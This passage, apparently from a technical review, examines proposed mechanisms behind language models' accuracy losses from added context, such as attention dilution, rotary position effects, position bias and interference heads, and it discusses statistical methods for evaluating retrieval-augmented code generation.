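Moving information around a prompt can show where a model fails, but not why. Researchers have proposed several causes inside the model, and the earlier experiments provide good tests of them. Du and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B lost accuracy with whitespace in front of a whole problem and also with masked filler inside it. Gu and colleagues found that similar code did harm in prompts where API information helped. No single proposal accounts for all three results. The compositionality gap describes a pattern of right and wrong answers, not the process that produces it, so it is not a rival explanation.

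### Diluted attention

An attention head is one of the many attention operations in a layer. It computes its weights from scores for how well each token so far matches the current position:

weight of token j = e^(score of j) / sum of e^(score) over all tokens

Suppose one relevant token scores d points higher than N other tokens, which all have the same score s. The relevant token contributes e^(s+d) to the sum, and the others contribute N × e^s. Dividing everything by e^s leaves:

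weight of the relevant token = e^d / (e^d + N)

With a lead of d = 6, e^d is about 403. The relevant token's weight then depends only on how many others there are:

| Other tokens (N) | Weight with d = 6 | Lead needed for a weight of one half (ln N) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.80 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.29 | 6.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 9.2 |
| 100,000 | 0.004 | 11.5 |

If dilution is the cause, every added token should do some harm, wherever it appears and whatever it contains. That would explain why adding whitespace before a whole problem lowers accuracy.

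One objection is that the lead in the last column has to grow by only 2.3 points each time the prompt becomes ten times longer, and a model can achieve this by multiplying all its scores by a factor that rises with length. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, note that the Qwen models and YaRN, a method for extending context windows, already do so. They analysed a simplified case in which all tokens are equally similar. When the factor was too small, the weights became nearly uniform and the tokens' representations became more alike, and when it was too large, each token attended only to itself. The factor at the boundary between these outcomes grew in proportion to the logarithm of the prompt's length.

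Real scores are less uniform. *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026) shows that the factor a head needs depends on how many competitors score close to the top, not just on prompt length. For Qwen-7B-Chat, on prompts longer than its 8,192-token training window, the best factor grew roughly as the square of the logarithm of prompt length. In a small model that learned its own factor, the growth was close to the square root of that logarithm.

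Their point also changes the calculation for code. Suppose that 9,900 of 10,000 other tokens score 12 points below the relevant one, as unrelated text might, and 100 score 6 points below it. The relevant token keeps a weight of 0.76 instead of 0.04. But adding 1,000 tokens of similar code that score only 3 points below it would reduce its weight to 0.02. If dilution works this way, a few plausible competitors can do more harm than a lot of neutral text, which fits the losses that Gu and colleagues saw with similar snippets.

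Two other objections to dilution are harder to answer. An 8-billion-parameter model has about a thousand attention heads, and a low weight in one matters little if another still concentrates on the right token. Some of Llama's heads could evidently do this, because it copied 97% of the exam questions perfectly across 30,000 tokens of essays. Dilution also doesn't explain the masking experiment, in which Llama lost most of its accuracy on code even though masked tokens have a weight of zero and add nothing to N.

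### How distance enters the score

The scores described so far ignore word order. Most open models add it with rotary position embedding, or RoPE. The model represents each token in a head as a list of numbers, takes the numbers in pairs, and treats each pair as an arrow that can turn on a flat surface. It turns every arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position in the prompt. When the head compares two tokens, only the difference between their positions affects the result. For tokens m positions apart, the score is a sum over the pairs:

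score(m) = a₁ cos(ω₁m + φ₁) + a₂ cos(ω₂m + φ₂) + …

The sizes a and starting angles φ come from the content of the two tokens, and each ω is the speed at which one pair turns. In a set-up like Llama 3's, the fastest pair makes more than 5,000 turns over 32,768 tokens, while the slowest makes about a hundredth of a turn. The fast pairs separate neighbouring tokens, and the slow ones hardly change over the whole prompt.

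With a sliding attention window, a head cannot attend directly to tokens outside the window. RoPE does not impose this limit, but the model may have had little training on the rotation angles that long distances produce. In *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?*, An, Zhang and colleagues (2024) counted how often each distance occurs in training. A text of L tokens contains L − i pairs of tokens that are i positions apart, so a text of 2,048 tokens contains 2,047 pairs at a distance of 1 and only one at a distance of 2,047. Many training texts are also short, which makes long distances even rarer. In a widely used collection with texts cut to 2,048 tokens, distances of 1,536 or more made up less than 5% of all distances.

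An and colleagues trained two models of 1.3 billion parameters from scratch, one on texts of up to 2,048 tokens and one on texts of up to 4,096. At intervals, they hid four six-digit numbers in a prompt and recorded the longest prompt from which the model could still retrieve at least two. The model trained on longer texts could do this at 1,400 tokens after 400 billion tokens of training, while the other needed about a trillion. By the time each model could handle 1,280 tokens, its training data had included that distance about 100 billion times. How often a model had trained on a distance therefore predicted its usable length better than the nominal size of its context window.

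They then changed how trained models number token positions. Their method subtracts about a third of the training window from every large distance between tokens, so a Llama 3.1 model handles a token 100,000 positions back as if it were fewer than 60,000 back. With this change and no further training, the share of four-number tests that Llama-3.1-8B passed rose from 66.0% to 95.2%. At 128,000 tokens, scores on the RULER benchmark rose from 66.6 to 81.7 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and from 53.7 to 84.6 for Qwen2-72B.

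The gains were largest on tasks that required finding something. On a code-debugging task, Llama-3.1-8B improved from 22.8% to 26.9% and the 70-billion-parameter model from 29.2% to 32.8%. Llama-3.1-8B had trouble retrieving the numbers mainly at distances above 90,000 tokens, so rare distances are a poor explanation for the losses Du and colleagues measured in the same model with 7,500 tokens of filler.

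RoPE could also cause trouble at shorter distances. Wu, Du and Peng (2026), in *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?*, point out that the sum of cosines changes with the distance m even when the two tokens stay the same. A head might score "France" above "chair" as a match for "country" when both are near, but "chair" above "France" when both are further away. They call this semantic reversal. Weakening the fast pairs makes it less likely, but also makes it harder for the head to tell one position from the next. In their analysis of a single head, a given comparison cannot avoid both problems at once beyond a certain length.

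Reversal depends on distance and needs no competing text, so it could explain why masked filler does harm, but Wu and colleagues did not rerun the masking experiment. They measured the two weaknesses in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on 49 task settings. Reasoning tasks were relatively more prone to reversal, and tasks that required retrieving several items were more prone to confusing neighbouring positions. Adjusting the fast pairs in selected heads improved accuracy in just under two thirds of the settings, by as much as 20 points for Qwen and 25 for Llama. These figures overstate the likely gain for users, because Wu and colleagues tried several adjustments per setting and used the same questions to choose the best one and report its accuracy.

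Relative distance cannot explain every length effect. When whitespace comes before a whole problem, the distances between the problem's words are the same as in the short prompt, so RoPE gives each pair of words the same angles. Llama still lost accuracy. *Jet-Long* (2026), a method for extending context windows, treats unfamiliar positions and diluted attention as two separate causes of failure, which is the more sensible reading of these results.

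In *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025) removed explicit positions after training, then briefly recalibrated the models. The models then worked on prompts longer than those they had been trained on, without any training on long texts. The researchers concluded that models need explicit positions to learn efficiently but later rely on them too much. These results concern prompts beyond the training length, whereas most coding prompts are well within it.

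### Why the middle may have less influence

*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) argues that the U-shaped curve exists before training and does not depend on position encoding, including RoPE.

In a three-token prompt, an untrained attention head gives roughly equal weight to each token and the ones before it. After one layer, the first token's representation contains only itself, the second is half first token and half second, and the third contains a third of each. In the next layer, the third token averages those three mixtures, so its representation becomes 11/18 first token, 5/18 second and 2/18 third. The first token's share grows because it is already part of every later token's representation.

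Models also have residual connections, which add each layer's output to the token's existing representation instead of replacing it. If the old representation and the new output each count for half, the shares of influence after two layers become 32% for the first token, 24% for the middle token and 44% for the last.

Chowdhury measured this in an untrained 24-layer network by calculating how much each of 2,048 input tokens affected the final representation. The ranking of positions by influence matched the theory with a correlation of 0.99, and switching RoPE off hardly changed it. The trained model kept the broad U but also had sharp peaks. When Chowdhury joined 300-token excerpts from unrelated documents, the peaks appeared at the joins. A prompt assembled from retrieved snippets has many such joins, so a snippet's first and last lines might have more influence than its middle. However,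 the experiment did not involve code or measure answers.

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) traced the advantage of early tokens to the rule that each token attends only to earlier ones. Its theory models only attention and predicts that all influence shifts to the first token as layers are added, which does not happen in real models. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) added residual connections whose strength varies by layer. This reduced the average mismatch with measured influence from 0.62 to 0.09 across 30 combinations of model and dataset. In this theory, residual connections and position encodings both favour recent tokens, which offsets the bias towards early ones.

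These theories predict influence rather than accuracy, and Chowdhury does not claim that one measures the other. *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (2026) adds that the two ingredients produce a U, with weak influence in the middle, only under further conditions on the model and task. This fits the evidence on code, where Štorek and colleagues found that the same models could copy a function from any position but predicted its output much less well from some positions than others. A bias built into the network cannot by itself explain why the weak region depends on the task.

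### Interference by irrelevant text

Adding only a few words can also hurt a model's performance, and in that case the length of the prompt and the distance within it are unlikely causes. *The Intrusion Pathway* examines how this happens in five base models, which have not had the further training that teaches models to follow instructions. A typical prompt is "The capital of Germany is", which the model should continue with "Berlin". The table shows how the score for "Berlin" changes when one more sentence or word is added before the prompt.

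| Text added before the prompt | Change in the score for "Berlin" |
|---|---|
| Germany's capital city is Berlin. | +4.8 |
| The capital of France is Paris. | +1.8 |
| Calculator. | −0.2 |
| Computers are useful. | −1.1 |
| Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently. | −2.3 |
| The capital of Germany is Munich. | −2.6 |

The model turns these scores into probabilities with the same exponential formula that a head uses for attention weights. A drop of 2.3 in the score of "Berlin" therefore cuts its odds against any word whose score stays the same to a tenth. In this example, a true sentence about computers lowered the score of "Berlin" nearly as much as a false one about Germany.

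The researchers found that the information the model had attached to "Germany" was still in the network. Some attention heads copied words from the irrelevant sentence to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word. In each model, the researchers ranked the heads that attended to the irrelevant sentence and gave less support to the right answer, and called the top twenty "intrusion heads". Most were in the last third of the layers, except in GPT-2 XL.

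The copied words raised the scores of related words but did not directly lower the score of "Berlin". That score fell mainly because the heads drew less support from the question. This resembles dilution, except that in Llama, Mistral and Pythia, most of the attention that moved to the irrelevant sentence came from the marker at the start of the text, and little came from the words of the question.

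Three interventions test this account:

- Blocking selected heads. The researchers chose about ten intrusion heads in each model, 1% of the total, leaving out those that also help the model use relevant text. They stopped these heads from attending to the added text when the model predicted the next word. On four tasks with distracting text, two of them arithmetic and two question answering, this recovered 57% of the lost accuracy on average. On one of the arithmetic tasks, Llama-3.1-8B scored 64% without distraction, 47% with it, and 59% with the heads blocked.
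- Replacing the final state. They ran the model on the clean prompt, saved its internal state at the last position, and inserted it into the distracted run. This recovered 97.6% of the loss.
- Restoring a whole block of layers. They replaced the outputs of all the attention heads in the middle third of the network with those from a clean run. In four of the five models, this recovered 41–90% of the lost score, but the same change removed 45–87% of the benefit of helpful text.

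The high figure for replacing the final state is less impressive than it looks. In three of the four models used for that test, the researchers inserted the clean state at layer 30, with only a couple of layers left. By then the state largely determines the next word, so restoring it is close to supplying the clean answer. Blocking heads is more informative because it needs no clean run and leaves the rest of the network alone. Blocking twenty heads, including some that also help the model use relevant text, recovered only 30.5%.

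This account fits some models better than others. An irrelevant sentence raised the average score of the right answer in Qwen2.5-7B. In a separate test on factual questions, blocking twenty heads made the right answer more probable in Mistral, Pythia and GPT-2 XL. It made no reliable difference in Qwen, and it made the right answer less probable in Llama when the irrelevant text was a paragraph.

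Prompts that mix helpful and irrelevant text are the closest to retrieval-augmented code generation. On these prompts, blocking the heads' access to all the added text lowered the probability of the right answer in Llama, Mistral and Qwen. To block only the irrelevant text, the researchers had to mark it in advance. A coding tool with those labels could leave the irrelevant text out of the prompt.

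If interference is the cause, a short, unrelated snippet can be enough to make a model fail, and adding more unrelated text should make little difference. In the experiments, the right answer's score fell at first but levelled off at about 50 tokens of irrelevant text, and the position of that text made no clear difference. Interference therefore doesn't explain the steady losses between 7,500 and 30,000 tokens or any effect of position. The experiments used short factual questions, arithmetic and reading comprehension. Nobody appears to have looked for intrusion heads while a model writes code, where much of the prompt is neither clearly relevant nor clearly irrelevant.

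### Shortened reasoning

Added context can change how much reasoning a model writes before it answers. Rodionov and colleagues gave five reasoning models the same problems in four ways: alone, after 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare, after an earlier and unrelated problem in the same conversation, and together with a second problem in one request. On olympiad mathematics and graduate-level science questions, the models usually wrote less reasoning in the three settings with added text than when they saw the problem alone. Gemini 3 Flash Preview had the largest cut, 74%, on science questions that followed an earlier problem. Its accuracy fell only from 89.6% to 88.7%, so shorter reasoning does not always make answers much less accurate.

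Added context shortened the models' reasoning mostly after they reached a first candidate answer. On 500 mathematics problems, Qwen3-32B reached that answer after 797 tokens when given the problem alone and after 698 when text from Shakespeare came before it. The reasoning that followed, where the model would normally check its work, shrank by 36%.

A shorter check could be a result of the reasoning itself, since an easy derivation needs less checking. To rule this out, Rodionov and colleagues took nearly finished reasoning that Qwen3-32B had written with added context and deleted the last 64 tokens. They then had the model write 64 new tokens with different amounts of Shakespeare in the prompt. The reasoning up to that point was identical in every case:

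| Outcome within 64 tokens | No added context | 128 tokens added | 16,000 tokens added |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reasoning ended | 21% | 26% | 46% |
| The text contained "Wait" | 11% | 10% | 5% |
| The text contained "But" | 46% | 38% | 20% |

The added text therefore made the model more likely to stop and less likely to write the words that usually begin a check. The effect varied between models. In the same test on reasoning that Gemma 4 31B had written after Shakespeare, the share of traces that ended was 16.1% with or without Shakespeare in the prompt, but 32.9% when an earlier problem came before the current one.

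Added context also raised stated confidence. Given the same partial solutions, Qwen3-32B chose the top level of a verbal confidence scale in 41% of cases without added context and in 85% with 16,000 added tokens. On a numerical scale, the increase was much smaller, from 82% to 90%.

If too little checking caused the lost accuracy, more checking should restore it. Rodionov and colleagues took reasoning that two models had written with Shakespeare in the prompt and added an instruction to check everything again. On the olympiad problems, Gemma's accuracy rose from 67.0% to 68.3% when Shakespeare stayed in the prompt and to 71.8% when it was removed, close to the 72.7% it scored on the problems alone. Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy rose from 67.8% to 68.5% and 69.3%, respectively, well below the 74.5% it scored on the problems alone.

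Rodionov and colleagues got a similar result when they trained Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, on reasoning examples with irrelevant text added. Afterwards it reasoned almost as long with 32,000 tokens of Shakespeare as without, but its accuracy on the 500 mathematics problems still fell from 96.1% to 93.8%. Shorter reasoning is therefore at most part of the cause. It also cannot explain failures in models that answer directly, and Lee and colleagues found that similar text made reasoning longer. Rodionov and colleagues do not explain what happens inside the network to shorten the reasoning.

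Unlike most research on mechanisms, this study includes a test of writing code. Two of the models attempted the LiveCodeBench problems in the same four settings, but with shorter passages of Shakespeare. The table gives the percentage of problems each solved and the average number of reasoning tokens per problem.

| Setting | Qwen3.5-27B, solved | Qwen3.5-27B, tokens | gpt-oss-120b, solved | gpt-oss-120b, tokens |
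|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem alone | 87 | 22,837 | 89 | 10,666 |
| After Shakespeare | 85 | 17,429 | 88 | 7,173 |
| After an earlier problem | 81 | 6,222 | 83 | 6,156 |
| Two problems together | 78 and 78 | 16,302 | 51 and 86 | 7,675 |

Adding an earlier problem to the context lowered each model's score by six points, or nearly four standard errors. This did more harm than adding a much longer passage of Shakespeare, which the model could easily dismiss. Earlier conversation is a common kind of added context in coding tools. Qwen also shortened its reasoning by 73% after an earlier problem, compared with 24% after Shakespeare.

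Posing two problems together did the most harm, but shortened reasoning does not explain the worst result well. gpt-oss-120b solved 51% of the problems that came first in a pair and 86% of those that came second, yet both models shortened their reasoning by about the same proportion, 28–29%. On the olympiad problems, gpt-oss-120b scored almost equally on first and second problems (63.8% and 64.3%), so it is not generally worse at whichever problem comes first. It may have left out the first program or combined the two programs in a way that the tests could not separate. Examining the failed answers would settle this, but Rodionov and colleagues do not analyse them.

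## Evaluating retrieval-augmented code generation

Most evaluations of retrieval-augmented code generation report how well the search finds the right documents and what share of tasks the model then solves. Many also include a run in which the experimenter supplies the correct documents directly. Published data show that better search does not always give better code, that other prompts can beat the correct documents, and that added context can do harm without lowering the average, although people who choose a retrieval system from these numbers usually assume otherwise.

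### Better search and better code

In *CodeRAG-Bench*, Wang and colleagues measured both search quality and solved tasks on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench. They scored search quality with NDCG@10, which is higher when the correct files appear near the top of the first ten results. A word-matching search scored 43.0 and an OpenAI embedding search scored 43.3, but GPT-4o solved 6.7% of the tasks with files from the word-matching search and 21.0% with files from the embedding search. A search from the company Voyage scored only 29.1, yet GPT-4o solved 15.7% of the tasks with its results. NDCG@10 measures only where the correct files rank, not how the other files in the prompt might affect the model.

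Those results come from 2024. *ContextBench* (2026) is a larger benchmark of this kind, with 1,136 tasks from 66 repositories in eight languages. Expert developers marked the code that each task requires, and the benchmark compares it with the code that an agent inspects. Five agent programs, all running GPT-5, attempted 500 of the tasks:

| Agent program | Share of required lines found | Share of inspected lines that were required | Tasks solved |
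|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless | 46.1% | 31.8% | 45.2% |
| mini-SWE-agent | 60.6% | 30.1% | 47.2% |
| SWE-agent | 47.6% | 22.8% | 49.0% |
| OpenHands | 47.2% | 20.3% | 49.0% |
| Prometheus | 58.4% | 19.5% | 51.2% |

The agents that read the least irrelevant code solved the fewest tasks, so someone choosing an agent by the precision of its search would have picked the one with the lowest solve rate. This doesn't mean that irrelevant code helps, because the agents differ in many other ways and the six-point gap between the first and last rows is less than two standard errors.

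When the agent program stayed the same and the model changed, models that found a larger share of the required files also solved more tasks, as expected. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked first on both measures, followed by GPT-5, Devstral 2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is weak evidence that finding the files caused the successes, because there were only four models and a stronger model is probably better at both searching and repairing. Agents also often inspected the right code but didn't use it in their final patch.

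Models can fail many tasks even when retrieval is perfect. In *Learning from Execution*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested models on two specialised programming libraries, first with no documentation and then with the documentation of every function the task required. The table gives pass@1 in percent.

| Model | ndonnx, no documentation | ndonnx, all required | Numba, no documentation | Numba, all required |
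|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 12.19 | 44.79 | 26.10 | 27.43 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.26 | 51.48 | 52.94 | 53.48 |
| GLM-4-Plus | 34.91 | 56.21 | 52.41 | 56.68 |

Documentation helped greatly with ndonnx, but every score stayed below 60%. In one failed program, the model called Python's `len` on an ndonnx array, which doesn't support it. In another, it used the right functions but treated the sum of a row as its mean. Documentation helped little on the Numba tasks, partly because their descriptions and starter code already contained strong hints about how to write the program.

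### The correct documents as an upper limit

Wang and colleagues identified the correct documents for most of their tasks and ran each model without documents, with the correct ones, and with the top five search results. They intended the run with correct documents as an estimate of the best possible result. These are pass@1 scores in percent, with the best of five search methods in the last column:

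| Benchmark | Model | No documents | Correct documents | Best search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepoEval (functions in real projects) | StarCoder2-7B | 26.5 | 42.0 | 53.9 |
| RepoEval | GPT-3.5-turbo | 23.9 | 39.1 | 49.6 |
| DS-1000 (data science) | StarCoder2-7B | 29.2 | 30.0 | 36.7 |
| DS-1000 | GPT-3.5-turbo | 43.7 | 42.9 | 37.4 |
| SWE-bench Lite | GPT-4o | 2.3 | 30.7 | 21.7 |

The correct documents gave the best results on SWE-bench Lite, as expected, but on RepoEval search results beat them by more than ten points for both models. Picking the best of five searches favours search slightly, but not enough to explain that gap. Wang and colleagues suggest that the search results contained other useful context.

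On MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, StarCoder2-7B solved more problems when its prompt contained solutions to other problems (50.4–53.4%) than when it contained the solution to the same problem (34.8%). Five solved examples may have shown the model what form of answer the tests expected. The result should be treated with some caution because the paper gives two different scores for this model without documents, 10.4% and 2.4%.

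Correct documents can also fail to help a model that already knows their contents. GPT-4o scored 52.7% on DS-1000 without documents and 51.2% with the correct ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Wang and colleagues suspected that the model had memorized the common libraries, so they looked at the tasks in another benchmark, ODEX, that use its 20 rarest libraries. On these, GPT-4o's score rose from 20.7% to 27.6% with documents. Every score on this subset is a multiple of 1/29, so it seems to contain 29 tasks, and the gain would be only two tasks.

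The label "correct" also covers very different material:

- For HumanEval, Wang and colleagues supplied the problem's own solution. StarCoder2-7B rose from 31.7% to 94.5%, which mostly measures copying.
- Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Meet API Documentation*, turned the code examples in library documentation into tasks. In most of their experiments, the document they supplied still contained the example that the task came from.
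- *SpecAgent* (2025) lets a search agent read the correct implementation while it chooses material from other files, then removes any block that copies or paraphrases the target function.
- *SWE-Opt* (2026) supplies the files that the developer's patch changed. The model may also need to read a file that the developer didn't have to change.

*ContextBench* has the most careful definition of required code. Its annotators traced the code that each patch depends on, then checked that GPT-5 could write a passing patch from that code alone, usually within five attempts. A second annotator removed anything unnecessary. For 82 tasks with two different correct patches, the required code overlapped by 95% on average. These checks show that the required code is usually sufficient for GPT-5, but another arrangement or some extra code could still give a higher success rate.

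A run with the correct documents is one more prompt to compare. Its score is not an upper limit or a fair estimate of what a better search would achieve. Gu and colleagues compared eight conditions, and a prompt with perfect API information scored well below the best one because adding in-file context raised the score.

### Gains and losses behind an average

Suppose a developer tests 200 tasks once without retrieval and once with it. The model solves 60 tasks without retrieval and 70 with it, so the pass rate rises from 30% to 35%. The results for each task look like this:

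| | Passes with retrieval | Fails with retrieval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes without retrieval | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Fails without retrieval | 25 | 115 | 140 |
| Total | 70 | 130 | 200 |

With retrieval, the model solved 25 tasks it had failed without it, but failed 15 it had solved, a quarter of its earlier successes. Ten gains and no losses would have raised the score by the same five points, though a user would notice the difference.

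McNemar's test checks whether the improvement could be due to chance. It ignores the 160 tasks whose result stayed the same and asks whether the 40 flips split unevenly enough:

(gained − lost)² / (gained + lost) = (25 − 15)² / 40 = 2.5

If gains and losses were equally likely, the probability of a value at least this large would be about 0.11. An exact calculation, which is better for so few flips, gives 0.15. Both are above the usual threshold of 0.05. Getting below it would take at least 27 gains against 13 losses. The same proportions on 400 tasks would give 50 gains, 30 losses and a probability of about 0.025.

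The test cannot show whether retrieval caused the 15 losses, since it would find no effect even with 60 gains and 60 losses. That requires a noise floor, which is the number of tasks lost when the same prompt is run twice. Suppose the model always solves 40 of the 200 tasks, solves another 40 half the time, and never solves the rest. It will solve about 60 tasks in any run. If the developer runs the identical prompt twice, each of the 40 uncertain tasks has a one in four chance of passing first and failing second, so about ten tasks will be lost and about ten gained. Retrieval might then be responsible for only about five of the 15 losses.

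*Repoformer* contains a real table of this kind, for 455 functions from RepoEval:

| Model | Pass rate without retrieval | With retrieval | Gained | Lost | Share of solved tasks lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-Mono 16B | 23.74% | 24.18% | 25 | 23 | 21% |
| StarCoderBase 1B | 22.20% | 25.71% | 32 | 16 | 16% |
| StarCoder 16B | 34.73% | 42.86% | 53 | 16 | 10% |

CodeGen-Mono 16B's average pass rate changed by less than half a point, even though 48 tasks switched between passing and failing. McNemar's test detects no net effect for that model, a fairly clear gain for StarCoderBase and a very clear gain for StarCoder. CodeGen-Mono 2B is omitted because its 37 gains and 18 losses don't match its reported pass rates. These models are old, but a nearly unchanged average can hide many such switches in any model.

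### Instability and the worst-affected tasks

One run per condition cannot separate real losses from chance. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, the nonsense-word experiment, Zhang and colleagues estimated the probability of success on each question by sampling repeatedly. For question i, let s(i, 0) be that probability with no added context and s(i, j) the probability with added context j. With M different contexts, the change is:

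Δ(i) = [s(i, 1) + … + s(i, M)] / M − s(i, 0)

They summarise the changes over N questions in two ways:

instability = [|Δ(1)| + … + |Δ(N)|] / N

worst-tail degradation = −(average of Δ over the 10% of questions with the lowest Δ)

Suppose the chance of success rises by 40 percentage points on one of ten questions, falls by 40 points on another and stays the same on the rest. The average change is zero, but instability is 8 points and worst-tail degradation is 40 points.

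Both measures come out above zero even when context has no effect, because random errors don't cancel in absolute values and the worst tenth always includes some questions that did worse by chance. Zhang and colleagues therefore subtracted a noise floor, estimated from 1,000 bootstrap resamples of the answers given without added context. For GPT-5.5 on the science questions of GPQA, this correction reduced the worst-tail loss from 28.9 points to 12.2, so more than half of the apparent loss was noise.

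The subtraction can remove too much, since noise adds less to a measure when the real changes are large. As a check, they picked the worst-affected questions using half of the samples and measured the loss on the other half. The loss was 15.6 points for GPT-5.5 on GPQA, and this method usually gave slightly higher estimates than the subtraction for the other models too.

The table gives the largest value for each model across four benchmarks, in percentage points, after subtracting the noise floor from the last two columns:

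| Model | Largest change in average accuracy | Largest instability | Largest worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.9 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.1 | 6.2 | 26.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.1 | 3.6 | 15.3 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 3.6 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.9 | 6.9 | 27.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 8.5 | 13.6 | 34.4 |

Mistral Large 3's average accuracy on GPQA fell by 3 points, but its success rate on the worst-affected tenth of the questions fell by 53.2 points. Gemini's largest average change was a gain, so a large instability isn't enough to tell whether the context mostly helped or hurt.

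Added context made different models fail on different questions. On two of the benchmarks, the average correlation between the changes in any two models was 0.00. Random error can't explain this on MMLU-Pro, the one of the two that consists of exam questions, because the changes measured in two halves of one model's samples had an average correlation of 0.73. A list of questions that are fragile for one model would therefore be almost no use for another.

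Letting GPT-5.4 reason even a little before answering sharply reduced both measures, but more reasoning didn't reliably reduce the worst-tail loss further. Adding only ten tokens of made-up words caused some instability.

None of the four benchmarks involves writing code. A program can fail in more ways than a multiple-choice answer, but most coding agents reason and can run tests, so the effect on code could be larger or smaller.

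### A grid of conditions

The methods above reveal how much harm occurs, but finding its cause requires changing one thing at a time. For `invoice_total`, suppose that the request takes 500 tokens, the API information another 500 and the code of the file 6,000. Six prompts cover the main possibilities:

| Material before the request, in order | Input tokens | What the comparison identifies |
|---|---|---|
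| Nothing | 500 | The starting point |
| API information | 1,000 | Against nothing: whether the API information supplies something missing |
| File code | 6,500 | Against nothing: whether the file supplies something missing |
| API information, file code | 7,000 | Against API information only: tasks lost or gained when the file is present |
| File code, API information | 7,000 | Against the previous row: the effect of arrangement, which combines distance and order |
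| API information, neutral text | 7,000 | Against API information, file code: the effect of the file's content at equal length and distance |

Comparing the last row with the prompt that has only API information also mixes the effects of length and distance. A seventh prompt, with the neutral text above the API information, would separate them and use another 7,000 tokens. The neutral text should be ordinary prose, because long runs of spaces did unusual damage in earlier experiments. A condition known to help is also worth including, like the positive control in the documentation study, and API information alone can serve as one here.

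Each prompt needs repeated samples. If a model solves a task half the time, the difference in success rate between two sets of 20 samples has a standard error of 16 percentage points, and with five samples per set it is 32. Twenty samples per prompt can therefore detect a drop from 90% to 30%, but not one from 50% to 40%.

With 200 tasks, six prompts per task and 20 samples per prompt, the model writes 24,000 programs. It processes 116 million input tokens if it rereads the prompt for every sample, and 5.8 million if the software stores the processed prompt and reuses it for all 20. *CARET* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) estimates that with caching, a whole batch of samples costs about 1.1 times as much as one completion. Its completions had at most 64 tokens, so the saving would be smaller for longer completions such as whole functions.

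Agents are much more expensive to test. *ContextBench* reports an average cost of $0.45 per task for GPT-5, and at that rate 24,000 runs would cost about $10,800. Testing every combination of the added material also doubles the number of prompts with each added piece. Ten retrieved snippets have 1,024 combinations, but leaving out one snippet at a time takes only ten extra prompts.

A developer can save money by running a few samples on every task and then taking more for the tasks that appear to have changed. The developer must then measure the change using only the new samples. Otherwise, tasks selected because their first samples failed by chance will make the added context look more harmful than it is.

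*Agent Retrieval Bench* (Qin and Xie, 2026) reports a small experiment that varied which files were in a GPT-5.5 agent's prompt at the start. On each of 45 coding tasks, the agent could search a project and had to choose up to three files to read. Its F1 score combines the share of needed files it chose with the share of its chosen files that were needed.

| Files in the prompt at the start | Average score | Found a needed file | Tool calls | Tasks improved | Tasks worsened |
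|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.322 | 51% | 3.7 | – | – |
| Random, not needed | 0.344 | 73% | 8.5 | 27% | 33% |
| From an embedding search | 0.373 | 76% | 5.5 | 29% | 36% |
| From two searches combined | 0.397 | 80% | 5.4 | 42% | 33% |
| The correct files | 0.634 | 100% | 4.2 | 64% | 18% |

When given random files, the agent searched for longer and found a needed file far more often. Without the random-file condition, nearly all of the rise from 51% to 76% would have been attributed to the search system. The embedding search also raised the average score, but it lowered the score on more tasks than it improved. Even with the correct files, the agent scored lower on eight of the 45 tasks. Qin and Xie ran each condition once, so some of these changes are surely due to chance. The agent also didn't write any code.

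### Retrieving only when it helps

If retrieval helps some tasks and hurts others, a system could try to use it only where it helps. *Repoformer* trains a model to make this decision from the code around the cursor. To create the training labels, a small model filled 360,000 gaps in Python code with and without retrieved snippets, and a gap was labeled as needing retrieval if the snippets brought the result closer to the original code. Before completing code, the trained model estimates the probability that retrieval will help and requests it only if that probability is above a set threshold.

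The trained models clearly beat untrained ones of the same size that always used retrieval, mainly because training had made them better at using or ignoring retrieved snippets. On a test of completing several lines, the untrained 1-billion-parameter model scored 63.73 for similarity to the original code. The trained model scored 69.95 when it always used retrieval and 69.97 when it chose whether to retrieve. Choosing let it skip a quarter of the searches without lowering its score, and made completion 16–28% faster on other tests. However, retrieval would have helped in 22% of the whole-function tasks where the model skipped it.

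*MRCoder* later found that *Repoformer* did worse than plain retrieval on whole functions. Its explanation is that choosing and using the right snippets matters more than deciding whether to search.

A simpler approach returns no files when the best search score is low. Qin and Xie tested this with 345 tasks that needed files from the project and 50 whose cause lay outside it, such as a bug in another library. The system succeeded if its top 20 results included a needed file or, for the 50 outside tasks, if it returned nothing. A word-matching search succeeded on 49.9% of the tasks when it always returned files and on 29.4% when it could return none. Two other search methods also did worse when they could return none. Requests paired with the wrong project were easy to detect from the scores, but a bug in an outside library often looks like a bug in the project.

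The most recent approach, CARET, uses agreement among the model's own answers to choose between prompts. It builds two prompts from different search methods and draws several completions from the first. If the completions disagree, it draws more from the second prompt and keeps whichever set agrees more. In tests with a 1.3-billion-parameter model, the most common completion was right on 72–89% of the tasks where at least 90% of samples agreed, and on 2–8% of those where at most 20% did.

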